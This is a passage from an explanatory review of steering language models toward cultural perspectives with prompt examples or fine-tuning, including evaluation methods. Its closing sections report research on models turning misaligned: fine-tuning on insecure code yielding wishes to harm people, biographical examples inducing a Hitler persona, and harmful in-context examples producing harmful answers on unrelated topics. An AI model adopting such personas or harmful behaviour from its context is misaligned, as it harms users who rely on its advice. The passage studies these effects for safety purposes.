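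The researchers sampled five answers from the base model for each question and looked for the one closest to the assistant's. URIAL's original examples made the models' answers somewhat more like the assistant's. Using the assistant's answers in the examples and choosing examples similar to the question both helped further. The best prompt also contained a summary of the assistant's answer to the test question. With this summary, Llama 2 reached an overlap of 0.31 on the controversial questions and 0.33 on the open requests.

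This is good evidence that the assistant's answers lie within the base model's range, which supports the superficial alignment hypothesis for this kind of question. It is much weaker evidence that examples can replace fine-tuning, because the summary in the prompt comes from an assistant, and anyone who has an assistant could use its answer directly. The comparison also seems to be between the base model's best of five attempts and the assistant's average. Fine-tuning makes the model give such answers reliably and without a hint, which is most of what users want from fine-tuning.

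Lake and colleagues also examined what fine-tuning removes. The base model usually answered a controversial question with a yes or a no, and its answers varied between attempts. The chat model was more consistent and much more often gave both sides in a single long answer. Base-model answers with content missing from the chat model's answers were usually of little help. Fine-tuning had thus replaced distributional pluralism with Overton pluralism. This is good for a general assistant, but it also creates an even-handed default that perspective demonstrations have to overcome.

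### Moving a prompt into the weights

Choosing examples at first doesn't rule out fine-tuning later, because the examples can supply the training data. In context distillation, which Askell and colleagues used in 2021 with their sample conversations, a model learns to answer without a prompt as it previously answered with one. If C is the prompt, x a question, y an answer, θ₀ the original weights and θ the new ones, training tries to minimise

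average over questions x of KL[p(y | C, x; θ₀) ‖ p(y | x; θ)]

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the prompted model gives a certain answer 80% of the time, the new model should give it 80% of the time without the prompt.

The divergence can be split into two parts:

KL = [a term that does not depend on θ] − [average of log p(y | x; θ) over answers y from the prompted model]

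Only the second part changes during training, so a simple way to carry out the method is to collect answers from the prompted model, delete the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining questions and answers.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, built an assistant largely in this way. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, starts with the 65-billion-weight LLaMA base model and has four stages:

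1. The base model writes a large set of questions, starting from 195 prompts written by people. Twenty of these prompts describe kinds of question that a model may be unable to answer, such as those about future events.
2. The base model answers the questions with 16 written principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Each example includes "internal thoughts" that name the relevant principles before the answer.
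3. The researchers delete the principles, examples and thoughts, and fine-tune the base model on its own answers.
4. They prompt the resulting model to answer at greater length and distil that behaviour into the weights as well.

One example question is who is president of the United States in 2025. The internal thoughts state that the model's knowledge ends in 2021 and cite the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. The answer says that the model can't know, names the president at the time of its training and suggests checking a current source. After fine-tuning, the model should respond this way without any of the principles in its prompt.

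People wrote fewer than 300 lines for the whole process, compared with about 77,000 annotations for InstructGPT. Removing the principles and examples from the prompt also saved more than 1,700 tokens per request. The fine-tuned model did better on alignment tests than the prompted model that produced its training answers. Sun and colleagues think training directly on good answers may have helped the behaviour generalise.

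On a test where the model picks the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers, accuracy rose from 77% for the base model to 85% after the third stage. Most of the gain was in harmlessness, which rose from 71% to 91%, while honesty rose only from 72% to 74%. The final stage made answers fuller but lowered overall accuracy to 83%. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the finished model, Dromedary, ranked above two assistants of the time, Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003, but below ChatGPT.

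Examples were still useful after fine-tuning. In the comparison judged by GPT-4, the researchers put two sample conversations in Dromedary's prompt to improve its answers. The model also sometimes broke the principles it was trained on by inventing facts. Distillation preserves mistakes in the prompted answers, so it makes sense to inspect a sample before training on them.

### Training on a model's own picture of a country

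For cultural values, the easiest training data to get are the answers a model gives when its prompt names a country. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) describes CultureSPA, a method that uses such answers. Llama 3 8B wrote about 13,000 more questions from an initial 260 in the World Values Survey. It answered each one first with no country named in the prompt, then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept only the answers that changed when the prompt named a country, about 62,000 in all, and fine-tuned the model on them.

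They reasoned that an answer that never changes is more likely to reflect the model's bias than the country's values. An experiment supported this. Training on unchanged answers alone improved the match for countries such as Canada and Britain but worsened it for Asian and African ones.

Their score is the one Wang, Zhu and Sang used for reasoning models, where 100 is a perfect match. They also ran Choenni and Shutova's method as an in-context baseline. Another prompt asked the model to consider how the country's culture relates to others. These are the averages over 18 countries:

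| Prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| Country named, other cultures considered | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| Country named, five survey examples | 67.33 | 68.45 |
| Country named, other cultures considered, five survey examples | 67.66 | 69.11 |

Adding examples to a prompt that named the country improved the score by 1.11 points, fine-tuning improved it by 1.07, and doing both improved it by 2.23, very close to the sum of the separate gains. Xu and colleagues left prompts with survey examples but no country name out of their main results because those prompts performed poorly. These gains are small, but they suggest that examples can still help a fine-tuned model.

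The averages hide a large difference between the methods, which appears in the scores for single countries:

| Country | Country named | Examples added | Fine-tuned, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolivia | 60.42 | 68.77 | 62.78 |
| Thailand | 67.08 | 74.26 | 67.74 |
| India | 63.14 | 69.27 | 63.92 |
| China | 65.51 | 71.00 | 65.10 |
| Nigeria | 60.46 | 58.59 | 62.81 |
| Australia | 69.47 | 64.29 | 71.44 |
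| United States | 70.31 | 64.97 | 72.54 |

Examples raised the score by more than five points in four countries and lowered it by more than five in two. Fine-tuning never changed a score by more than three points, and its largest loss was 1.45 points. The examples contained real survey answers, so they could supply information about Bolivia that the model lacked. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers could only draw on associations it already had with the country. For the United States and Australia, where the model's usual answers were already fairly close, the examples mostly made them worse. It would be sensible to add survey examples only for countries where a test shows that they help.

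Fine-tuning had little effect on general ability. Knowledge scores stayed about the same, school mathematics fell from 79.3% to 77.9%, and instruction following rose slightly. The researchers also trained the model on answers it gave when considering other cultures. That version scored 68.01 with only the country's name in its prompt, while the original model scored 67.50 with the longer prompt. In SELF-ALIGN, too, the trained model slightly outperformed the prompted model that had produced its training data.

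### Rewarding a model for following norms

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score what the model writes, but not a correct answer for every training question. In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) based the scores on the World Values Survey. They chose 62 questions on which countries disagree, turned each country's most common answers into statements of its norms, and sorted the statements into eight groups, such as religion and work ethics. During training, a small Qwen model with 3 billion weights answered 500 questions for each country. GPT-4o mini compared each answer with the relevant group of norms and scored it +1 if it supported at least one norm, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive.

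The experiment covered nine countries and included Choenni and Shutova's survey examples as a baseline, so it is the most direct comparison here of cultural examples with fine-tuning. It also included ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers from CultureLLM, an earlier method that expands survey questions into training data. Besides the World Values Survey, the tests were the Hofstede questionnaire and a set of content moderation tasks, such as spotting offensive language. These are the averages of their figures for the nine countries:

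| Method | WVS match (higher is better) | Hofstede distance (lower is better) | Moderation score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 245.9 | 41.2 |
| Survey examples in the prompt | 75.1 | 269.3 | 31.6 |
| Fine-tuning, one model per country | 75.9 | 163.5 | 42.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, one model per country | 79.5 | 120.0 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuning, one model for all | 79.5 | 135.0 | 42.1 |
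| Reinforcement learning, one model for all | 82.8 | 117.7 | 48.2 |

On the World Values Survey, examples did nearly as well as fine-tuning a separate model for each country, and better for Bangladesh, China and Iraq. On the other two tests, classifying offensive comments and answering the Hofstede questionnaire, the model did worse with the examples than without them. Survey statements have little to do with classifying an offensive comment, and Zhao, Li and colleagues suspect that they gave the model conflicting cues. A sensible application would leave them out of such requests. The Hofstede result is more troubling for the method because that questionnaire is also about values. It suggests that survey examples may improve answers to similar survey questions without conveying a broader outlook, at least to a model this small.

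Reinforcement learning has an unfair advantage on the World Values Survey test because its rewards came from the same survey, so its results on the other tests are more convincing. The judge is also imperfect, agreeing with human labels on 81% of 101 sampled answers, all graded against Chinese norms.

Ordinary fine-tuning also showed a weakness on open questions. One question was whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model trained with rewards for Iraq answered yes, citing the importance of family. The fine-tuned model gave a long list of considerations, even though it chose the common Iraqi answers on the related survey questions. GPT-4o preferred the reward-trained model's open answers for most countries, but it judged them against the same survey norms that had shaped the rewards.

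Zhao, Li and colleagues got better survey results by training one model on all their countries than by training a separate model for each, and so did Xu and colleagues. Xu and colleagues suggest that learning the countries together may help a model tell them apart. The joint models also had many times more training data, which could account for some of the difference.

### Training on word associations

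A model fine-tuned on survey answers and then tested with a survey may have learned little beyond how to answer surveys. *ALIGN* (Liu, Shrestha and Huang, 2025), which appeared at the ACL conference in 2026, avoided this problem by training on word associations, the first words that come to mind when people are given a word. For "red", Americans tend to give words like "danger" and "stop", while Chinese respondents give "happiness" and "luck". The researchers fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on associations from one country or the other. Some models learned to generate the associations, and others learned through reinforcement learning to rank them by how often people gave them.

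They then asked each model 221 World Values Survey questions in the country's main language and measured how far its distribution of answers was from the population's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained models in each column below had learned that country's associations.

| Model | Distance from Americans | Distance from Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 0.324 | 0.459 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, generating | 0.392 | 0.421 |
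| Llama 3.1 8B, ranking | 0.288 | 0.334 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 0.388 | 0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, generating | 0.355 | 0.325 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ranking | 0.353 | 0.374 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, untrained | 0.262 | 0.328 |

Training improved the match in seven of eight cases. The exception was Llama, whose match with Americans got worse when it learned to generate associations. Neither way of training was reliably better, and Liu, Shrestha and Huang can't explain why each suited a different country.

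On the 50 questions that most divide China and the United States, Qwen's answers were closer to the Chinese ones on 13 before training and 25 afterwards. Llama moved less, from 20 to 24. Training also cut the probability that Qwen would choose freedom over equality from 83% to 33%, close to the 34% of Chinese respondents who chose it. It is remarkable that training on lists of associated words can shift answers about freedom or religion at all. Even so, half of Qwen's answers to the 50 questions were still closer to the American ones.

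The study compares trained models only with untrained ones, and no prompt named a country or included examples. It therefore can't show whether training on millions of associations works better than prompting with five survey answers, or even with just the words "someone from China". The last row of the table also suggests that using a larger model could be a simpler option, since an untrained one matched Chinese answers about as well as the best small trained model.

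Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had models role-play social situations set in a particular culture, then fine-tuned models on the resulting dialogues. The fine-tuned models matched the World Values Survey more closely.

None of the three cultural studies whose results appear above tested the prediction prompt that worked best for most newer models in Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment. They also did not compare fine-tuning with written norms in the prompt, which did better than survey examples in Wang, Zhu and Sang's tests of small reasoning models. The three studies' results may therefore make fine-tuning look more necessary than it is.

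### Making the choice

The cost of a long prompt depends on how often people use it. If training costs F, the examples add t tokens to each request and one input token costs c, fine-tuning pays for itself after

n = F / (t × c) requests

Suppose training and testing a fine-tuned model costs $200, and input tokens cost $0.20 per million. Including 1,000 tokens of examples in the prompt then adds $0.0002 to each request, so fine-tuning pays for itself after a million requests. If the examples are five short survey statements totaling 100 tokens, it takes ten million requests. Reusing the processed examples lowers the cost of prompting further, while hosting a separate model raises the cost of fine-tuning.

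Ease of revision is often a stronger reason to prefer examples. When a new survey wave comes out, someone can replace the answers in a prompt within minutes and compare the results with the old ones. A fine-tuned model has to be retrained and retested. Dierking and colleagues also found that training a model towards one side can make it harder to steer to another. To limit this risk, Liu, Shrestha and Huang recommend storing each country's training as a small set of added weights, loading them only when needed, and using the original model for everyone else.

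For most applications, a reasonable order is to start with an existing assistant and a prompt, add examples if they improve results on held-out test questions, and fine-tune only when the prompt has become too long or stops helping. The prompted assistant's answers can then serve as training data.

| Consideration | Examples suit | Fine-tuning suits |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Up to a few dozen good examples | A few thousand good examples, or a well-tested prompt that can generate them |
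| Number of cultures served | A changing list, or countries with good survey data that the model knows poorly | A stable list, with one model trained on all the countries and the country still named in the prompt |
| Cost per query | Short examples, modest traffic, or software that reuses the processed prompt | Long prompts and heavy traffic |
| Multi-turn use | Single answers, or short conversations if the examples also have several turns | Long conversations |
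| Ease of revision | Values, wording or survey data that change often | Behaviour that should stay the same for months |

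## Measuring whether the examples worked

Ratings suit quality demonstrations, which have worked if people find the model's answers better. Perspective demonstrations need a record of real people's answers, because they have worked if the model's answers come closer to what those people said, whether or not anyone finds them good. Using the wrong test can mislead, since a judge of helpfulness may mark down a faithful report of an unpopular view, and a survey can't show whether an explanation of rain is clear.

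### Model judges and their biases

Most published ratings of quality demonstrations come from another language model. This judge receives a question, one or more answers and some criteria. It either grades each answer, as in Lin and colleagues' scores from 1 to 5, or picks the better of two. Researchers can turn many such choices into a win rate or into Elo ratings, which also rank chess players by their results against one another.

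Judges tend to favour longer answers and certain styles, and quality demonstrations change both length and style. If a judge gives an extra 0.1 points for 80 words that add nothing, a 0.1-point improvement from adding those words is entirely bias. Correcting for length, as AlpacaEval 2.0 does, doesn't remove bias from tone and layout.

Whether a preference for style is a bias depends on the criterion. If users enjoy a friendly tone, it can fairly raise the grade for engagement but not for factuality. One way to separate style from substance is to take the answers the model gave without examples, rewrite them in the new style while keeping their content, and have the judge grade the rewrites too. If the rewrites score as well as the answers produced with examples, the examples improved only the style.

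The order of two answers also affects a judge's choice. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment that compared two ways of doing the same amount of judging. GPT-4 agreed with people on 60.9% of comparisons when it judged each pair repeatedly in one order, and on 62.5% when it judged each pair in different orders. ChatGPT's agreement with people rose from 55.6% to 58.7%.

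Models may also favour their own answers. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) had open models respond to a situation and later choose between their own response and one written in advance. A comparison scored 1 if the model chose its own response in both orders, −1 if it chose the other response in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 model configurations with enough usable data preferred their own responses, with a median score of 0.79. Some of those responses may have been better, so the score doesn't measure favouritism alone. The result is still a good reason not to let a model judge comparisons that include its own answers, and to have people rate a sample without knowing which prompt produced each answer.

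### Comparing answers with what people said

Majority match is the share of a model's answers that agree with a population's most common answer. Distributional alignment compares the whole spread of answers. A simple measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ × [sum over answers a of |p(a) − q(a)|]

Here p(a) is the share of people who give answer a, and q(a) is the share of the model's answers that are a. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common.

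Suppose a population splits 60 to 40 on a question. A model that always gives the majority answer matches the majority every time, but its distance from the population's split is ½ × (|0.6 − 1| + |0.4 − 0|) = 0.4. A model that splits 60 to 40 the same way has a distance of 0. Its most common answer is also the majority's, but only 60% of its answers match the majority when scored separately.

Another approach, used in many Spectrum Suite tasks, is to predict one person's held-out answers from their other answers. The table shows how three models would score on the 60–40 question without any information about the individual respondents.

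| Model's answers | Answers that match the majority | Total variation distance | Correct predictions for individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the majority answer | 100% | 0.4 | 60% |
| 60–40 split | 60% | 0 | 52% |
| 50–50 split | 50% | 0.1 | 50% |

Without information about individuals, the best way to predict their answers is to always give the majority answer, so a method has to beat 60% here to show that it has learned something about a person. In the last row, the model that divides its answers equally has a much smaller distance than the model that always gives the majority answer, even though it uses no information about the population. A distance is therefore hard to interpret without the score for equal shares beside it.

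Total variation also ignores the order of the answers on a scale. If everyone says "very important" and the model always says "rather important", the distance is 1, the same as if it had said "not at all important". *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how far answers must move along the scale. On a four-point scale, the distance between "very important" and "rather important" is one step out of a possible three.

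Estimating a model's spread of answers takes many samples. With ten samples, a model that matches a population's 60 to 40 split will appear, on average, 0.12 away from it. With 100 samples, the apparent distance falls to about 0.04. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) reports that KL divergence needs several hundred samples to become fully stable, and that always taking the most probable token misestimates both the average answer and the spread.

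A model can match the population on every question and still combine the answers in ways that people don't. Suppose 60% of people say yes to both of two questions and the other 40% say no to both. A model that answers each question independently, with a 60% chance of yes, has a distance of 0 on both. But it says yes to both only 36% of the time, and 48% of the time it says yes to one and no to the other, which nobody in the population did. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) argues for checking correlations between answers for this reason, and found that the methods it tested failed to preserve them.

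Simulated individuals can also be too typical of their group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) reports a homogenisation rate, based on how close answers lie to the group's centre. The rate ranged from 55% to 83% for five models, compared with about 50% for human data.

### CommunityBench

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, which appeared in January 2026, tested 17 models on several of these measures at once. The benchmark has 12,149 items from 6,919 online communities on Reddit. A typical item contains a post, four comments on it and a profile of the community written by GPT-4o. The model has four tasks:

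- choose the comment the community prefers
- predict how the community's preferences divide among the comments
- write a reply that suits the community
- identify the community from its preferences

These are the results for four of the models, all from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Preferred comment chosen | Divergence from the community's spread (lower is better) | Top comment correct in the predicted spread | Community identified | Elo rating for writing |
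|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.3% | 0.136 | 33.5% | 82.3% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 38.6% | 0.131 | 32.3% | 84.3% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37.3% | 0.114 | 34.5% | 82.2% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31.5% | 0.113 | 9.6% | 29.2% | 812 |

Even the best score for choosing the preferred comment is modest, since guessing among four comments would be right 25% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 came first of all 17 models on divergence and writing but last on picking the top comment from its predicted spread and on identifying the community, so any one of these measures alone could make it look like the best model or the worst. Lin and Wei attribute its failures to reasoning models being weak at rigid classification. Another possible cause is the 1,024-token output limit, which might have cut off some of its reasoning before it answered. Near-equal predictions could also produce a low divergence with little knowledge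 of the community, as in the 50–50 example.

Three models, including GPT-4o, judged the writing contest by majority vote. DeepSeek-R1 won and was not a judge, so judges favouring their own answers can't explain the result, but a preference for the length or style of DeepSeek-R1's answers might.

The target also has weaknesses. Reddit shows only a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so Lin and Wei estimated the upvotes and used each comment's share of them as the community's preference. Voters may not belong to the community, and early comments have more time to collect votes. Accuracy was lower for small communities, which a developer is least likely to know well. Models did best with raw conversations from a community, worse with a summary, and worst with only a brief description, which supports using real examples.

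### From survey answers to conversation

A model that scores well on a survey may not do as well in conversation, since the evidence so far suggests that a model's survey answers only weakly predict its behavior elsewhere.

Shen and colleagues asked models 206 World Values Survey questions and had GPT-4 write everyday situations based on them. In one situation, written for a question about the importance of family, a spouse suggests that elderly parents move in. The models rated two possible responses, preparing a room and proposing a nearby care home. The correlation between a model's survey answers and its ratings of the matching actions was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

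People's choices, like models', only partly match their survey answers. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to a standard values questionnaire with choices in dilemmas based on 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. The correlation between the two was 0.32 for ten models and 0.41 for 47 Americans. When the Americans saw a dilemma a second time, they made the same choice only 69.4% of the time, which limits how well any questionnaire could predict their choices.

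The values a model expresses in free text differ even more from its questionnaire answers. Chetvergov and colleagues used the same situations to compare how models rated responses, chose between responses, and answered in their own words. In one case, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but chose the alternative in all eight comparisons that included that response. Its own answer was about legal options and safety. Across models, the typical correlation between rankings of ten values was 0.73 for ratings and choices, but 0.43 for ratings and free answers. The correlation between a separate questionnaire and free answers was only 0.04. Some of this drop may come from the scoring, because automatic scorers inferred the values in the free answers and often disagreed about the same text.

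### Turning survey questions into dilemmas

One way to narrow the gap is to replace abstract questions with concrete choices. When the *LKValues* (2026) survey asked Sri Lankans how important "political freedom" was, many chose "not very important" options, but they endorsed the idea more strongly when a question described it in a scenario. *LKValues* attributes the difference to respondents' unfamiliarity with the term rather than a rejection of the value.

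In June 2026, Dang and colleagues applied this idea to ten World Values Survey topics, such as trust, national pride and the importance of God. One dilemma is whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, used in place of a direct question about how important religion is. Gemini 2.5 Flash drafted the dilemmas, and the researchers selected 600 about family, work and law, keeping half for testing. They measured the probability the model gave to each option, so the model could not avoid the question with a neutral reply. When questioned directly, Llama had refused 10% to 30% of the time, depending on the prompt.

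Two people and Claude Opus 4.7 checked the 300 test dilemmas for relevance, neutrality and realism, and a majority accepted 296. In a more demanding check, 65 Vietnamese respondents answered the ten survey questions and then 30 dilemmas. Their survey answers correlated significantly with their dilemma choices on six of the ten topics, most strongly on the importance of God (0.65), respect for authority (0.58) and homosexuality (0.57). Dang and colleagues count trust among the six, but its correlation was −0.30, which is hard to read as support. Happiness, petition signing, national pride and priorities for the country showed no significant correlation. The happiness dilemmas set happiness against duty, so people's choices in them are weak evidence of how happy they are. The method therefore has reasonable support for about half its topics, in one country.

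The researchers then tried to shift the choices of three small models by steering their hidden states, the internal numbers that pass from layer to layer. They gave each model every training dilemma with one option and then with the other, and averaged the differences between the resulting hidden states. Adding a multiple of this average at four layers shifted the model's later choices towards one side.

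Steering combined with a detailed profile of a country's typical respondent brought the models significantly closer to the country's position on a two-dimensional map of values in 22 of 24 tests. Qwen's distance from India was 3.59 with no country in the prompt, 3.48 with an instruction to be a person from India, 2.40 with the profile, and 0.63 with the profile and steering. Llama moved much less, from 2.45 to 1.86.

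Steering clearly changed the models' choices more than prompts did, but the researchers had chosen its strength to minimise the distance to the same target on other dilemmas. They also didn't test whether the steered models expressed Indian values in conversation. Some of the profiles look wrong. The typical Mexican is "Not at all happy" and the typical Dane "Not very happy", although surveys regularly find high levels of happiness in both countries. A reversed scale may have caused this. Reading a few of the prompts made from survey data before running the test could catch such errors.

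### Wording, order and format

Khan and colleagues showed that the effects of option order and format can be larger than the differences between countries. They also tested models indirectly by asking them to compare cover letters rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences changed when the prompt asked for a reason before the rating, or described the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

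Leaving out a neutral option can make a model appear to have a preference. Earlier research reported that GPT-4o valued the lives of people from some countries above others. Khan and colleagues reproduced such a ranking with a four-point scale, but when they added "No preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, followed this up by comparing the noise in a model's answer to a question with the differences between models:

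noise-to-signal ratio = (variation across repeated samples + variation across prompt wordings) / variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, or 42%. Changing only the tone of the prompt, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the map of values, about the distance between some countries. But all ten models that the researchers could place on the map were on the self-expression side, as in earlier work that found a Western lean. Broad conclusions may therefore hold even if exact positions are unreliable.

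The denominator makes this a strict test, because models that resemble one another will have a high ratio even if each is fairly steady. When evaluating demonstrations, it makes more sense to compare the noise with the shift the examples produce.

*GYROval* partly answers the sceptics. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models 224 dilemmas that varied the topic and the model's role, and repeated the test with 11 of them in Russian and at another temperature. Under every change, the models' rankings stayed more similar than chance would produce. Their scores were much less stable. On average, the models chose the option scored as secular or emancipative 57% of the time when acting as an agent and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. Models in the middle of the ranking also moved by 9 to 14 places between roles.

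Didenko and colleagues did not reword the dilemmas, and they kept the options in a fixed order. The option they counted came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where they could classify it automatically, so a model that just prefers second options would seem to hold strong values. Even without that problem, stable rankings would help mainly in choosing between models. Matching a country depends on the scores themselves, which shifted.

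Larger models gave more stable answers in Shen and colleagues' tests, so some of this noise may shrink as models improve. Checking is still necessary, because even GPT-4o had a noise-to-signal ratio above 1 on six of ten questions.

### Choosing whose answers to match

A national average can fail to describe anyone in the country. If half the people answer 1 on a ten-point scale and half answer 10, the average is 5.5. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, sorted about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents into five types, such as idealists and conformists, and found that countries differ mainly in the proportions of each type. The largest type made up 37.1% of all respondents and the smallest 10.5%. Of the 21 models they examined closely, more than half gave less varied answers than the people of any country.

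Scoring a model on whether it matches the majority's answer ignores minority views. Suppose 80% of a country belongs to one religious community and 20% to another, and the two disagree about divorce. A model can score 100% without ever giving the smaller community's answer. A model that matches the distribution gives both answers, but which one a user gets is random. Distributional alignment is therefore a good target for simulating a survey, but an assistant talking to one person needs to know more about that person or ask.

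Language is a poor substitute for a population. A question in German may come from Austria or Switzerland, and one in Arabic from any of about twenty countries. Within a country, speakers of a minority language may hold different views from the majority. Evaluators should first name the people they want to represent, then choose a test language that suits them.

Survey answers also go out of date, so a model could lose points for matching current opinion if it has changed since the interviews. Researchers can compare the last two survey waves to find the questions whose answers change quickly, and report those separately.

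### Survey answers as the standard

The best argument for using survey answers is that they come from representative samples and no AI developer chose them. Anyone can check a score against the published data. Without surveys, the standard would often be one expert's or one model's idea of a culture, which is more likely to be a stereotype. A model's survey answers are only weakly linked to its choices, but much the same is true of people, so this is no reason to stop using surveys for models while still using them for people.

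A more serious objection is that surveys don't record what people want from an assistant. Someone with strict views on contraception may still want plain medical facts when asking about it, and may not want a chatbot to repeat the national majority's opinion. SPICA addresses this more directly by having a group's members rate actual responses, though this costs more and covers fewer people. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) summarises another objection, from Bravansky and colleagues, that cultural alignment should be interactive and two-way instead of built into fixed datasets.

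Survey answers are a sound way to test whether examples help a model predict a population's opinions. They are also a useful first test of whether an assistant suits that population, but ratings from people in the population should count for more.

### A minimum test

A test of perspective demonstrations should include at least the following:

1. **Held-out items.** Keep the test questions out of the examples and out of any search for good examples. Score all of them, because retesting only the failures makes chance look like improvement. Detecting a difference of three percentage points typically takes about 1,000 questions, by an estimate that Didenko and colleagues cite, so small gains on one country's survey mean little.
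2. **Another group's examples.** This is the control missing from Choenni and Shutova's experiment. Suppose a model matches Romania on 60% of questions without examples, 70% with Romanian examples and 66% with Pakistani ones. Only four of the ten points then depend on the examples being Romanian. The comparison matters because models' answers for different countries can be very similar. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found them bunched near the middle of almost every scale, where they may be close to a target by accident.
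3. **Repeated samples.** Draw them at the temperature the application will use. At temperature 0, the thousands of answers that Didenko and colleagues collected from each model were typically worth only about 227 independent ones, roughly one per dilemma. To compare distributions, use at least 100 samples per question or read the probabilities directly.
4. **Shuffled order.** Give each question with its options in both directions, and try several wordings and answer formats. Shuffle the examples too. The gain should be larger than the changes these variations cause.
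5. **Open-ended questions.** Ask for advice or an explanation on related subjects, and have members of the group rate the answers without knowing which prompt produced them. *AlignCultura* (2026) lists four faults to look for: stereotypes, treating a diverse culture as uniform, vague or excessive refusals, and applying a norm in the wrong setting. In its tests, 54.9% of answers from a Qwen model had at least one.

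## Checking for effects the examples were not meant to have

A prompt with five Romanian answers about religion might bring a model's answers on religion closer to those of Romanians, but also change its advice about money or health. A test made up of survey questions would miss the second change. Examples can also make a group look more uniform, or more different from other groups, than it is.

### From a few answers to a whole character

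If examples are evidence about an author, they are also evidence about what else that author might say. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to training. They expect training on an answer to make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. For example, fine-tuning a model to put security holes in code can make it express a wish to harm people, because the kind of person who would write such code is more likely to have that wish.

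Perspective demonstrations depend on the same process, since five answers about immigration are useful only if they affect how the model answers a sixth question. This process causes problems when the model infers something that isn't true of the group, or that nobody would want in an assistant.

Harmless examples can have this effect too. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts made of biographical facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his birthplace and favourite music, none of which identified him on its own. After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to answer as Hitler. On 38 questions about other subjects, its average alignment score fell from about 91 to 74 on a scale of 0 to 100, as graded by another model. GPT-4.1 was less prone to adopting this persona. Checking each example for offensive content would have found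 nothing wrong. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* gives a similar warning about filtering data for fine-tuning.

Up to 90 examples about German cities, Israeli dishes or bird names produced almost no change of persona, probably because they don't point to a character the model knows well. An average survey respondent is also a much less distinctive character than Hitler, so using survey answers as examples will probably have milder side effects.

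A reader who tried a similar experiment found that Llama often remarked that it had been given someone's profile to work out. Berczi and colleagues had seen the same thing and agree that personas induced by examples are largely role-play. The personas are therefore less alarming as evidence about the model's own tendencies, but bad advice is just as harmful to a user when the model is role-playing.

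### Harmful answers on unrelated subjects

Emergent misalignment is when a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples alone could cause it. They put bad answers on one narrow subject in the prompt, then asked harmless questions about other subjects.

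All four model families tested (Gemini, Kimi-K2, Grok and Qwen) gave misaligned answers, sometimes after only two examples. With 16 examples, between 1% and 24% of answers were misaligned, depending on the model and the subject of the examples. Larger models were typically more susceptible, and reasoning before answering did not reliably prevent misaligned answers.

Afonin and colleagues explain this as a conflict between a model's safety aims and its tendency to follow the context. As they expected, models gave fewer harmful answers when told to put safety first and more when told to put the context first. The first result is weak support for their explanation, because an instruction to be safe should reduce harmful answers whatever their cause. The second is more informative, but it doesn't show which features of a context a model follows.

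Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, investigated that question by presenting the same eight harmful answers in different ways. When the answers were presented as documents to consult, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave misaligned answers less than 1% of the time. Presenting them as demonstrations raised that rate by 30 to 32 percentage points. The question-and-answer format had no effect when a label presented the pairs as other people's cases. Harmless answers of the same length also had no effect, even with an instruction to continue in the same way. The misaligned answers therefore depended on both harmful content and a reason for the model to treat it as behaviour to continue.

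Grok 4.1 showed a smaller gap, while GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none, so a model's size may matter less than how its developer trains it. Adding more examples didn't always make the effect stronger. In Gemini, it was strongest with two to eight examples and weakened in longer prompts as the model refused more often.

Few people would deliberately include reckless advice in demonstrations of quality or perspective, but a pool of real conversations can contain some, and a retrieval system may select several such examples at once. Persona examples are a more direct risk, since undesirable personas shifted Llama 2's answers more than desirable ones did.

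### Views that change as the context grows

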